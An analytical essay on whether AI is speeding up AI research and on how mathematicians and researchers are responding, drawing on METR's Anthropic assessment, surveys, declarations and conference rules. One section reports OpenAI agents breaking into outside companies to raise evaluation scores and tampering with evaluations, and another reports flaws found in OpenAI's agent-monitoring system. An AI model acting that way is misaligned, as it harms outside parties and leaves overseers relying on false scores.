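METR based its overall judgement on the interviews, the internal data and the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast Mowshowitz cites, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

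### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI research is speeding itself up only if AI is causing the faster progress. METR roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, and would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

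In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The figure also seems, at first, hard to reconcile with the company's models improving only twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both figures could be about right. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because labs use more training compute and partly because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

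Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the pace with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace. Her estimate is close to what the staff reported, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement may be luck.

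Producing more code per person doesn't always mean doing more useful work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) cites the company's August risk report, which said that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were producing about eight times as much code as before. A commenter on an analysis of that figure by Kwa, another METR researcher, argues that if half the work is something other than coding, and researchers need both in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the output. Much of the extra code is then probably for ideas that nobody would have bothered to try before.

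Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute for training a finished model. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as they did. In Tadepalli's formula, this takes about 5.3 times the labour if the experiment budget has grown at its usual rate, but only three times the labour if the budget is double what it would otherwise have been. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is less than half. But he infers the larger budget from Anthropic's incentives, so his conclusion depends on that guess.

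Tadepalli's distinction looks important in light of a later account by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that led the field, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance to about a sixth each year.

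Yet Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if labs now use much of their compute to find better algorithms and less of it to train any one finished model. In that case, the money link and the research link depend on each other, because AI makes researchers want more experiments and customers pay for the chips to run them. A board could refuse to buy those chips more easily than it could reject an idea that a model has already produced.

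Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What METR couldn't publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and most of what METR learned about bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also admits that it could lose access to companies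 in future if it criticises redactions.

People outside Anthropic therefore have to judge the research link from an index consistent with almost any value between 1.1 and 2.9 and an assessment by METR, which saw more than they can. The assessment deserves some weight because METR kept control of its conclusions and had publicly criticised Anthropic before, but nobody else can check it.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other labs how to go faster. If that is true, competition limits what the public can learn about the race between AI developers, even when a company is willing to give an evaluator access.

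### When did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report drew on a staff survey that had too few participants and questions that weren't detailed enough.

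The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

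Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the available methods are too imprecise to distinguish the two numbers. Anthropic itself judges which side of the threshold it is on, and that matters a great deal because, with uncertainty this wide, a company can honestly place itself on either side.

Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

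Cotra thinks the observed progress was already enough to meet the threshold. METR's estimate doesn't quite show this, because METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI was helping much. If Anthropic had an earlier and faster spell, progress could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice the policy's. Still, acting on an expectation is sensible for a threshold meant to give early warning, although outsiders can check an expectation even less easily than a redacted measurement.

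The company has conflicting incentives. Admitting to rapid acceleration invites regulation, but a business that plans to have AI speed up its own development also has reason to tell investors that it is succeeding.

### Who could interrupt the loop

On paper, a few identifiable people could slow Anthropic down. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that elects most of the board and whose members have no financial stake. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, so new shareholders can't outvote them to make the company go faster. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

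This makes Anthropic a good test of the tool model's prediction that a lab can slow down if its leaders want to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September, while METR was inside the company collecting the evidence that Anthropic's progress had doubled. That he asked for a slowdown while his own lab was speeding up seems to support the economic-process model.

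Amodei asked for everyone to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that, apart from giving evaluators access, the steps it supports have to apply across the industry. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have tried to slow the company down and failed. We know that the people with the votes decided not to slow down before others did, but we can't tell what would have happened if they had.

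Individual investors have even less influence. Will Hobbs, who runs investments at Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", and the billionaire Ken Fisher warned buyers to think twice. Anthropic still sold more shares than it had planned. If all investors lost interest, the $131 billion it already had and the $81 billion from the sale would cover over two years of compute at $90 billion a year, even without any revenue. A shortage of new money would probably slow the loop only later, when the larger commitments fall due.

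Managers have more immediate control over how they divide the compute. A chip running experiments can't serve customers at the same time, so they have to decide how much compute goes to products, new models and safety research. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The split would have been one of the best available records of what the company's leaders choose when their aims conflict.

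A model can start helping with research as soon as a company's employees have access to it, even if the public never does. METR therefore recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A company that holds a model back gives up revenue and may prevent misuse, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, so a late release doesn't necessarily slow research.

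### Agents that ignored their instructions

This account of the loop has so far assumed that AI systems do the research people ask for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into outside companies to score higher on a security evaluation, and METR later investigated their behaviour. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* quotes OpenAI as saying that, in the same month, five agents also interfered with evaluations on the company's own computers.

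This is evidence for the third possibility, that systems pursue aims nobody gave them. It matters particularly for research because labs measure their progress by scores. If the agents that do the research also tamper with the scoring, the people in charge may still make every decision but base those decisions on inaccurate scores. An evaluator that relies on the same benchmarks would have a similar problem.

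People's ability to monitor the agents was also imperfect. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. The tests covered the system as it stood up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

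OpenAI paused training after the break-in but had resumed by late August, when it was training the model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem. So OpenAI could stop for a while without losing its place among the leading labs. But it stopped because of an emergency, and its rivals had little reason to expect the pause to last.

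## Surveys and testimony from researchers

Much of what outsiders know about AI research inside Anthropic comes from interviews with around fifteen employees. Surveys cover far more people, most of whom work outside the labs. The survey questions are mainly about time, tools and careers, so we usually have to infer whether researchers feel that they direct AI or that it directs them.

### Time saved and ideas waiting

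*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used it every day. The study, by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

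Checking AI output uses up some of the time AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

If scientists save seven hours of a 40-hour week, as they estimate, they can do their old work in 33 hours and have time for about 21% more. Kusumegi and colleagues found a larger increase in preprints among AI adopters, 36% to 60%, though AI may not explain all of it. Perhaps scientists underestimate the time they save, or each paper now takes less work. The two studies cover different people and years, so the difference doesn't show that either is wrong.

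About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages, such as physical experiments. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, and with AI it thinks of twenty and tests nine. Its backlog now grows by eleven a month instead of two, even though it tests more than before.

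A longer backlog gives scientists more to choose from, but those surveyed also reported a tilt towards "safer questions". This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that grant proposals became more conventional when researchers relied more on language models. We can't tell from a survey whether the same people would have picked bolder questions without AI.

### Who suggests the idea?

Surveys of AI use also depend on people admitting to it. An Oxford University Press survey of about 2,600 researchers found that nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the full extent of their use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of those surveyed found it unclear how to disclose AI use to a journal. Confusion may therefore explain some of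 the nondisclosure.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Scientists exploring what to work on often asked the AI to propose directions. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to evaluate or refine it. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

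So these scientists mostly direct the AI once they have a question, but the AI has some influence over which questions they consider. Someone who picks one of five suggested directions would probably say in a survey that the choice was their own. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. The records cover only the chat, so they can't show whether a scientist who doesn't reply is checking the answer in a laboratory.

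OpenAI also surveyed 250 scientists, asking them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Of these, 97.6% expected it to come sooner with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* rightly points out that this is a forecast and doesn't show that AI has already sped up discovery.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) used records of about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's summary of the study (2026), scientists used Claude most for work it already did well, and less for the problems they called hardest. That suggests they use AI where it is useful, but it doesn't explain why they started using it, because an enthusiastic scientist and one under pressure from a department head would both begin with the tasks that AI does well.

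### Mathematicians without permanent jobs

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three doctoral students at MIT, thought that famous mathematicians with secure jobs had dominated the debate about AI. They collected anonymous answers for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* between 17 September and 8 October from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the US. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Almost all answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October. The form spread through email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so the response rate is unknown.

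One survey question asked respondents whether the probability of their continuing in academic mathematics had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". Of the 266 who answered, 69.9% said it had decreased. Alberto Romero gives more of the results in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

| Subject of the question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
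| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Brandenberger and colleagues say that the survey isn't rigorous data collection and that worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. If people whose chances had fallen were twice as likely to answer as others, the true share would be about 54% instead of 70%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 44%, which is still a large share for a change over a couple of months.

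The question didn't measure how far the probability had fallen, so someone who went from 95% to 90% gave the same answer as someone who went from 80% to 10%. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but fewer than one in ten had decided to do so. Romero's subtitle, "This is what a dying field looks like", is therefore premature.

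DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, reports that more than half of respondents would rather leave mathematics than have "proof digestion" become its main creative task. The term covers everything between formally checking a proof and the community understanding it deeply, including talks and textbooks. This is a problem for Nguyen's "village of mathematicians", because many of its members would have to come from this generation. The wording may have put some respondents off, though. One complained that AI companies had introduced the word "digestion" and asked that the survey stop using it.

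Brandenberger and colleagues also published about half of the written comments, chosen at random. Several describe AI affecting what people study, whether or not they use it. The risk that an AI system would solve the problem first had discouraged one respondent from at least two projects. Another, who doesn't use AI, felt unsure what to work on apart from their own unpublished problems.

A third researcher belonged to a group that had agreed to solve a problem with little help from AI. A visiting graduate student heard about the problem and later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. The group could choose how it worked, but it couldn't stop an outsider from solving the problem first.

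The publication data suggest that scientists who use AI gather around popular subjects, but some mathematicians avoid well-known problems because they fear being beaten to a solution. If enough mathematicians do this, the companies may be the only ones left working on those problems.

### Reasons for adopting AI

The multiple-choice questions in the MIT survey covered how people used AI and paid for it, but not why they used it. Among the 181 who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% used their own money. DeepTech's interpretation is that they paid mainly for fear of falling behind. They may also have paid because they found AI useful, even if they disliked using it. According to Radar Digital, among those who described their use, 85% used AI to search the literature, 68% to look for errors and 54% to prove specific results.

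*Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026) asked software engineering researchers more directly about pressure. It found that 55% felt pressure to use and learn about generative AI, and 58% felt pressure to link their research to it or collaborate with AI researchers. The second figure is more relevant to what steers research, because this pressure affects what researchers study as well as how they study it. But the question combined staying relevant, making progress in the field and getting funding, so we can't tell whether respondents were reacting to their employers, funders or rivals.

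Aiken and colleagues (2026) argue that academic incentives reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. They cite a worldwide survey from 2025 in which 58% of researchers used AI in their work, up from 37% the year before. Only 22% of the American respondents expected it to improve the quality of their work. The worldwide and American figures aren't directly comparable, but many researchers seem to have adopted AI for reasons other than quality.

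These reasons are easier to tell apart in the MIT survey's written comments than in its percentages. One doctoral student says learning things slowly is "less of an option" because their adviser expects heavy use of AI, a pressure the adviser could remove. Another respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feels "a competitive pressure" because others are speeding up. This respondent promises to follow any field-wide rules strictly, and perhaps to use AI even less than the rules allow.

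The second respondent is in a similar position to a lab in the two-lab game. The tool's usefulness is part of the problem, because nobody needs to fear a rival whose tool doesn't work. But the tool only has to help the rival publish, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the mathematics.

Some researchers limit their own use of AI. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, an early-career biologist describes holding back while learning skills they hope to teach later. A doctoral student in the MIT survey made the same choice but sees that students who use AI have more publications, which may make them more attractive to employers. Researchers who limit their use still have no control over how a hiring committee will compare them with others.

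### Reactions to the October release

Proofs and Prompts began collecting responses from mathematicians for *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) two days after OpenAI released its 372 results. The editors asked for gut feelings and printed names without affiliations or career stages. The collection is testimony from people who chose to write, so we would learn little about mathematicians in general by counting the opinions in it.

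Henry Wilton blames OpenAI, which he writes will happily wash away the mathematical community's structures for its own financial interests. He describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, worth only "the value we have given them". Among other things, he objects that OpenAI didn't name the papers' authors, submit the papers to journals or explain how it had selected the problems. People at OpenAI could have done each of these things differently.

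Leaving aside the labs' conduct, Tim Santens concludes that mathematics will need a massive transformation simply because such models exist. He had thought the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used a trick of his and two papers built on it. He was stunned, but he warns mathematicians against retreating to whatever they currently think only humans can do. He wants them to "radically expand" their idea of what a mathematician is.

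Xiaolei Wu's reaction shows how little control an ordinary user may have. He had often tried to get ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F, a famous object in group theory, has a property called amenability. OpenAI's release settled the question. Wu guesses that he lacked the newest model or enough tokens. He had picked the same problem as OpenAI and may have asked much the same question, but OpenAI had a model he couldn't use.

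Without data on career stages, we can't tell whether people with secure jobs were calmer. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol started a follow-up questionnaire partly to find out how opinions depend on people's position in the profession and the economy. Hagen (2026) says in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* that it won't be a rigorous survey. The answers are public, which may discourage job seekers from being frank.

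### In charge of a task but not of the field

The mathematician Matt Baker wrote in September that AI is "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career. He has used it to prove and formalise theorems, write software and proofread exams. In the same post, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), he asks how mathematicians can protect what matters before AI irreversibly destroys it. He could accurately describe himself in a survey as a satisfied user in full control if the questions were about his own work, but as alarmed if they were about the future of mathematics.

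People may also miss an effect on their own work. One respondent to the MIT survey gets stuck less often because AI keeps offering suggestions, but has overlooked a few obvious points that weren't among them. The respondent explains that it is hard to keep looking for a sixth idea when there are already five to choose from. Someone who hadn't noticed these oversights would have reported only the benefit.

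People can also feel powerless when they still have choices. One respondent calls AI "an inevitability" and thinks that anyone who doesn't use it will fall behind. Another complains that people talk about a wave of progress happening to mathematicians, when individuals and companies are making concrete decisions. The two may agree on the facts and disagree only about whether anyone could decide differently.

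They could also disagree about who decides. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* describes scientific communities as largely self-governing, because universities mostly defer to them when judging a scientist's work. A respondent to the MIT survey thinks that accountants, administrators and boards will decide whether mathematics gets money, students and office space. Another imagines an administrator comparing $2,000 worth of AI tokens for a professor with $40,000 a year for a postdoc. University budgets over the next few years will be better evidence on this than predictions.

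Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. If development continues at the same pace, that won't by itself confirm the economic-process model, because most AI researchers don't run labs. Their wishes could go unmet even if a few executives controlled everything.

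People can also misjudge what their colleagues want. Suppose that 12 of a department's 20 mathematicians would accept limits on AI in doctoral work, but each assumes that most of the others wouldn't. Nobody proposes a rule, and all 12 conclude that the change is inevitable. The department could discover the mistake by surveying its mathematicians on what they would accept and what they think their colleagues would.

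## Rules and appeals from research communities

A year before the MIT students sent out their questionnaire, mathematicians had begun finding out what their colleagues would accept. In September 2025 about sixty people from ten countries, most of them researchers, spent a week at Leiden University discussing machines in mathematical research. Sixteen of them then spent eight months on a statement of principles and, according to Gizmodo, published it only when they agreed on the complete text. Harris (2026), one of the sixteen, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that more than 2,100 mathematicians signed it within nine days.

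An appeal like this can help test whether the people who run the labs or competitive pressure determines what happens. If the people do, a good argument from the field they are affecting might change their plans. If competitive pressure does, we should expect them to give way only where doing so would barely weaken their competitive position. Researchers can also make rules for their own conferences, journals and departments without a company's consent, but these rules may not affect companies at all.

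### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June, warns that AI threatens the reliability of proofs, the crediting of earlier work, fair access to tools, careful evaluation of results, and mathematicians' freedom to choose their own questions. Without asking for a ban on AI, it calls on individual mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and consider whether their values are worth a delay in getting results. It also calls on professional societies to insist on peer review and help researchers negotiate with companies, and on governments to regulate the industry.

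Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who helped write the declaration, considers its appeal to companies the most crucial part, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. It is also the part mathematicians have the least power to enforce. The declaration says they have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their field. It asks that collaborations with industry meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, and that employees be free to speak about company policy. It doesn't ask companies to leave any problem alone or to slow down.

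The request for public computing is more ambitious. Alper and colleagues want governments to pay for computer clusters, and want mathematical organisations and funders to support laboratories that are financially independent of industry. Unlike disclosure rules, this could change who chooses the problems. But the declaration gives no budget or timetable, and a public laboratory would need a model about as good as the companies' models and the chips to run it.

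The International Mathematical Union, which represents mathematicians from all countries, endorsed the declaration. Its endorsement should help when mathematicians talk to governments and publishers. On 11 June, Harris called the declaration a success "by any measure", citing its signatures and endorsements. These show agreement among mathematicians, and he added that the work of getting anyone to respect the principles was only beginning.

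OpenAI replied on 1 August, in the announcement of its ten results. It expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including the declaration's signers, but disagreed with them about credit. The declaration reserves credit for people, whereas OpenAI credited the arguments to its model. OpenAI published the model's narration of its thinking along with the formal proofs. This is roughly the openness the signers wanted, though the company may have planned to do so anyway. The announcement also publicized the results before peer review, a practice the signers had complained about.

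### What followed the Fields medallists' declaration

The medallists' declaration of 11 September had nearly 8,000 endorsements after eleven days, about three times as many as the Leiden Declaration has gathered in total. OpenAI also responded more concretely, by approaching several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine unpaid members, publishes its recommendations and has no power to make decisions at any company. One member is Gowers, who had declined to sign the declaration.

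Another is Martin Hairer, who had signed. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that OpenAI's response to the declaration first prompted the group. He expects the labs to spin whatever the group says, and knows they can ignore it. But he thinks mathematicians could hardly complain about bad scholarship if they refused to explain how to do better. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been at all interested.

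OpenAI was talking to mathematicians before the declaration. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a summit at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in early August about what would be left for human mathematicians to do. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the company's new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The advisory group (AGMAI) had the narrower task of advising on the release of these existing results.

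AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. OpenAI released its results a week later. The advice is specific enough to compare with what OpenAI did.

| AGMAI's request of 29 September | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use | Published results from such a model and defended further tests |
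| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub page, with rules for revisions, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
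| Explain how it chose the problems and how many it failed to solve | Gave the number of attempts, but its announcement doesn't explain the choice |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, through independent nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI made small concessions on most points but none on the first. The Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians launched in September, considered the first point the central premise of AGMAI's advice. The day after the release, AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring it. The association also objected to the release of over 700 files at once and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

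The economic-process model would predict this pattern, because giving up the tests would have deprived OpenAI of publicity and a way to measure its models, while promising workshops required very little of it. But the model doesn't explain everything in the table. If almost all the results came from one standard prompt, as OpenAI says, publishing the prompts for the other 362 would also have taken little effort. Perhaps the company was in a hurry, or didn't want to reveal how it had worded some of the problems.

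OpenAI's largest release came 25 days after the medallists' declaration, but the dates alone don't show that the medallists failed. OpenAI had started training the model two weeks before the declaration, and had already solved over 100 problems when it announced the advisory group. AGMAI also asked labs to release significant results "as soon as possible", so OpenAI was partly following mathematicians' advice when it published quickly.

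We can't tell what the declaration achieved, because we don't know what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI might have released the same results in September and said nothing about failed attempts, as it had in August, or it might have improved its write-ups anyway, since it had been meeting mathematicians all summer. But the appeals did not stop OpenAI from trying open problems, since it kept announcing new results in October and November.

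### Physicists who held back a proof

In late October OpenAI tried a different way of releasing its work, announcing three more discoveries and giving each a team of outside "shepherds". According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the shepherds were to verify and explain the proofs, check whose work the proofs should have cited, and decide how to make the material public. One discovery was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between elementary particles, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense.

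Five physicists took charge of that proof, with David Gross as chair. They kept it private while they checked it, which gave outsiders more influence over the timing of a release than any of the appeals had. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians then pressed them to publish. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they hoped to release the formal version the following week, but the 1,147-page written proof would have to wait.

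The check was useful because a valid formal proof can still prove the wrong statement. The formal statement OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction is based on.

On 25 November the committee nevertheless released everything it still had, marked as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay before release. But they decided that a group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and that physicists should first discuss it openly, preferably through a professional society.

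In this case the pressure to publish came from scholars who believe in open access to proofs, and no investor or rival lab seems to have been involved. Many researchers dislike secrecy even more than haste, which complicates any plan to have them control the pace of AI research. OpenAI could presumably have published its own proof at any time, so the committee's control depended on the company's cooperation.

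### Rules for conferences, journals and jobs

Researchers can decide which papers their conferences accept without a company's cooperation. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for its 2027 edition. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

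In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in earlier editions. Submissions rose despite the rules, though they might have risen more without them. A limit of five papers only affects people who would otherwise submit six or more, so it wouldn't prevent growth from 800 newcomers submitting one paper each.

The other rules may have more effect. Making names public discourages people from submitting work they would be embarrassed to defend. A video takes some effort, but an author could read out an AI-written script, and viewers can't interrupt to ask questions. None of these rules affect a lab that is willing to publish on its own website.

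Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any earlier ones. They also want committees to test how well candidates understand their work.

Under the limit, a fourth recent paper would help an applicant only if it were better than one of the other three. Writing more papers would still help a little, because if one in ten of a person's AI-assisted papers is excellent, someone who writes thirty can expect to have three excellent ones to submit, while someone who writes five will probably have one or none. The test of understanding is therefore the more important half of the proposal, because preparing for questions about thirty papers is much harder than producing them.

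Departments can adopt such a rule one at a time, but a candidate usually applies to many of them. If ten of the fifty departments a candidate applies to count only three papers, the candidate still needs a long publication list for the other forty. The doctoral student who worries that AI users have more publications will have reason to worry until most employers adopt the rule.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the recommendations of thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met in October. They want departments to give less weight to the first proof of a result, particularly when AI can produce the argument with little work, and to give credit for exposition, new questions, formal proofs and maintaining shared projects. They also think a mathematician should get credit for an independent proof or real partial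 progress even if an AI system has done the same work. They suggest that departments might, for now, accept research statements without future plans, which would help young mathematicians who no longer know which of their projects will still be worth doing after the next AI release.

Journals and preprint repositories have had rules about AI for longer. In January 2023 *Nature*, *Science* and arXiv, where most mathematicians post their papers, all announced that an AI system couldn't be an author. arXiv also made authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they had produced it. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review, because it was receiving too many.

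These authorship rules conflict with OpenAI's position that naming human authors for an AI-generated proof would be dishonest. If no person wrote or understands a proof, no author would satisfy both the rules and OpenAI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out an odd compromise: the Navier–Stokes paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and models worked on it together. A company can avoid the conflict by publishing on its own website, where it doesn't need approval from a moderator or editor. The rules may therefore affect where AI-generated mathematics appears without affecting how much of it there is.

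Disclosure rules are also difficult to enforce on ordinary researchers. The Leiden Declaration calls for a section on tools in every paper, but nearly half of the journal authors in the Oxford University Press survey didn't fully acknowledge their use of AI. An editor can reject a paper that lacks such a section but usually can't tell whether the section is true.

### A test for human-led research

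Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, try to avoid rules that nobody can check. They assume that AI will be more accurate and efficient than people at the main tasks of science, so that their argument won't expire when the models improve. Science should still give people a lasting, shared understanding of the world, they argue, and should serve human ends. They derive a test with two parts:

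1. Researchers may delegate a task to AI only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. Accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Suppose a university team uses AI agents to look for a new antibiotic. A public funder, after talking to hospitals, has made drug-resistant infections a priority. The agents suggest 200 ways of attacking the bacteria and rank them. The lead researcher may choose the first on the list, but must have real authority to reject it, and must give reasons for the choice and answer for it. The agents also propose a method for screening compounds. The team may use it once they understand it well enough to judge whether it suits the problem.

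Robots can then screen 10,000 compounds. A doctoral student on the team should first do some of this work without AI, because otherwise the next generation won't be able to check it. The agents can repeat the analysis and correct a mislabelled graph on their own. But if they find an error that changes which compound looks best, the researchers have to understand what went wrong. A named author decides what the results mean and should be able to defend it in a talk without AI's help.

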